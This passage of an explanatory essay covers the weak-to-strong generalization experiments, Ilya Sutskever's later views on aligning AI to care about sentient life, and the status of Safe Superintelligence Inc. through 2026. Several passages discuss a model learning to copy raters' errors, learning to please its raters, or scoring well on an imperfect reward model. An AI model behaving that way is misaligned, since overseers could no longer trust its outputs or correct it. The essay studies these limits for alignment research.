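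The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny. The largest students often recovered over 50%.

Results were more mixed on chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move. Students recovered over 40% of the performance gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is a bad sign for supervising a superintelligence.

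The worst results came from reward modelling, the training of the reward function used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for alignment, and Burns and colleagues concluded from it that human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

They had more success when they changed the training. One method, the confidence loss, rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it slightly hurt the performance of small students and did not help on every dataset. For reward modelling, the best method was to train the models first on the conversations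 without the human ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

The team also tested a simple version of OpenAI's plan to have each model help align a slightly smarter successor. A small model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for a larger one still. This helped with chess, made little difference on language tasks and did not improve reward modelling. The full plan involved much more than labelling, but the result suggests that small steps between models will not be enough on their own.

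### What the experiments leave out

Burns and colleagues warned that their setup may be easier than the real problem. A superintelligence trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes, and might simply learn to give the same answers. The large models in the experiments were not especially good at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.

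GPT-4's training text also probably included people's answers to similar questions, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. The researchers partly addressed this worry by using AlexNet, the image network that Sutskever helped build in 2012, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had been trained without labels. The newer model did much better than AlexNet.

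Another difficulty is knowing when to stop training. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would not have.

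Later theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on how well the student can do, and traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The student should also not be trained for too long. These requirements for the supervisor are a problem for superalignment, because people judging work far beyond their own ability may be wrong without realising it.

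The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student will beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, so the result could be very useful in practice. They would still need a reason to believe the assumptions hold for a superintelligence.

None of this work does much to show how to make an AI care about people, the aim Sutskever described in 2023. The experiments show how to get a model to use its knowledge. A model that does well on the ethics questions can recognise cruelty but may not care about avoiding it.

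Better reward models could still help developers train an AI to behave as if it cared. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted human preferences and did not use them to train a chatbot. They left open whether the reward models would remain accurate once another model was learning to get high scores from them.

### A company with one product

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former colleague at OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. According to OODA Loop, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else" until it had built one.

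This was partly an answer to the commercial pressure that Leike had complained about at OpenAI. SSI's founders said their business model would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial demands. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the usual name for content moderation. He had made the same comparison when speaking to Strohband in 2023.

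The founders wrote that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Sutskever had told Patel much the same in March 2023. The founders did not say how they would make a superintelligence safe.

### An AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever gave the fullest account of his later thinking in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He proposed that companies should try to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". This aim is broader than the "pro-human" AI of 2023 because sentient life includes all beings that can feel.

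He thought it might also be an easier one, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suspected that people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is efficient, and that this leads to empathy, even towards animals. An AI might come to care about people in a similar way.

Sutskever had used animals to make the opposite point in his older remarks about highways. In 2025 he acknowledged that human empathy for animals might not be strong enough, and the way people treat most farm animals suggests that it isn't.

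He also gave no argument that AI will be sentient. If it is not, he loses his main reason for expecting the broader aim to be easier. But if it is, the aim becomes riskier for people, as Patel pointed out. There could eventually be trillions or quadrillions of sentient AIs, and people would then be a very small fraction of all sentient beings. An AI that cared about all of these beings equally might reasonably give a city's electricity to a billion AIs that needed it more.

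Sutskever accepted the point and said care for sentient life was possibly "not the best criterion". He still wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could consider. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he did not know how to do that. A cap would address a worry he raised a little later, that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal, such as caring for sentient life, so single-mindedly that people disliked the result.

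Working out how to build such an AI had not become much easier since 2023. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever called it mysterious how evolution gives people complicated desires. The desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because the nose detects particular chemicals. People also care about their social standing, but no sensor detects that, so the brain has to work it out from many clues.

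He had considered that evolution might mark a particular place in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there. He rejected this idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop the usual regions on the remaining side. None of his other ideas satisfied him either, so he could not say how engineers might give an AI such a desire.

His more promising idea was about generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and suggested that this might be part of why alignment is hard. A model may learn human values in a way that holds in familiar situations but fails in strange ones. If SSI found out why people learn more reliably, it might make AI both more capable and safer. But better generalization would not correct a model that had learned the wrong thing, such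 as pleasing its raters, and the model might keep doing it reliably in new situations.

Sutskever would not explain his ideas about generalization, saying that companies no longer discussed such things freely. He did suggest that human emotions work like a value function, which in machine learning estimates, partway through a task, how well it is going. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. This was a single case he remembered reading about, and he was fairly cautious about what it showed. It gives little reason to think that an AI needs anything like emotions.

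His use of the term AGI had also changed. It had earlier included the average undergraduate, but he now said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He compared the superintelligence he had in mind to a very gifted 15-year-old who could learn to be a doctor or a programmer. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. He gave no calculation for this range, and its upper end is twice the ten years he had mentioned in 2023.

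An AI that keeps learning on the job would also be harder to test. Its developers could examine it carefully before release and still not know how it would behave after a year of work in a hospital. Sutskever expected deployment to include a period of trial and error, which fits poorly with his comparison to nuclear safety unless the early mistakes are small.

He was also less sure about SSI's original plan. When Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He said this would spare the company the "rat race" of the market, but the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI before then. He believed that even most AI researchers could not imagine what was coming, and that governments and companies would take safety much more seriously once they had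 seen it.

Patel added that engineers had made aeroplanes and Linux safer mostly by using them and fixing what went wrong. Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually. He also said that over the past year he had come to see releasing AI in stages as more important, and that this might affect SSI's plans. This was a considerable change from SSI's earlier promise to do nothing else before building a safe superintelligence.

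### SSI in 2026

By then, SSI had lost one of its founders, Gross, who left for Meta in June 2025. Meta had also tried to buy the company, but Sutskever refused. He took over as chief executive and told staff and investors in SSI's *Updates* (2025), "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership that would give SSI about ten times as much computing power (Nvidia, 2026). Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his earlier comment to Patel that SSI had enough computing power to test its ideas but would need more to build the best possible system. Nvidia had seen some of SSI's secret research before it invested, which is a modest sign that the work is serious, though Nvidia also benefits when AI companies use its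 chips.

The announcement did not give the size of the investment, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) and other outlets put it at $5 billion. The total SSI has raised is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cited data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, showing more than $7 billion raised and a valuation of $32 billion. According to a Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had raised the $7 billion before Nvidia invested. But Sutskever had spoken of only $3 billion the previous November, which with Nvidia's reported $5 billion makes about $8 billion.

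In August 2026 rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in the company, said that it planned a launch that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever was silent. Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, then posted that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 acknowledged in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that Casado did not name the model, but other people quickly connected it with SSI and speculated that the company had built a model that could keep learning after its training ended. This would fit what Sutskever had described to Patel, which may be why the story seemed plausible.

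As of 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had published no model, product, paper or research demonstration, according to the forecaster FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that the company would release or announce anything before the end of the year.

The silence makes it hard to answer the obvious objection that SSI, a company founded for safety, is also trying to make AI more powerful as quickly as it can. Sutskever told Patel that a release would show competitors that "something different is possible" and that they would then try to work out how SSI did it. They might copy the capabilities without the safety.

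SSI says that safety and capabilities are both technical problems and that it works on them together, keeping safety ahead. There is a good case for working on them together, especially if poor generalization causes failures in both. But the promise to keep safety ahead means little unless someone can measure both, and SSI has not said how it measures them. Publishing its safety research would let outsiders judge the claim and let other companies use the results. FutureSearch reports that Sutskever intends to keep the company's main research secret but has left open the possibility of publishing its safety research. By mid-November, SSI had published neither.
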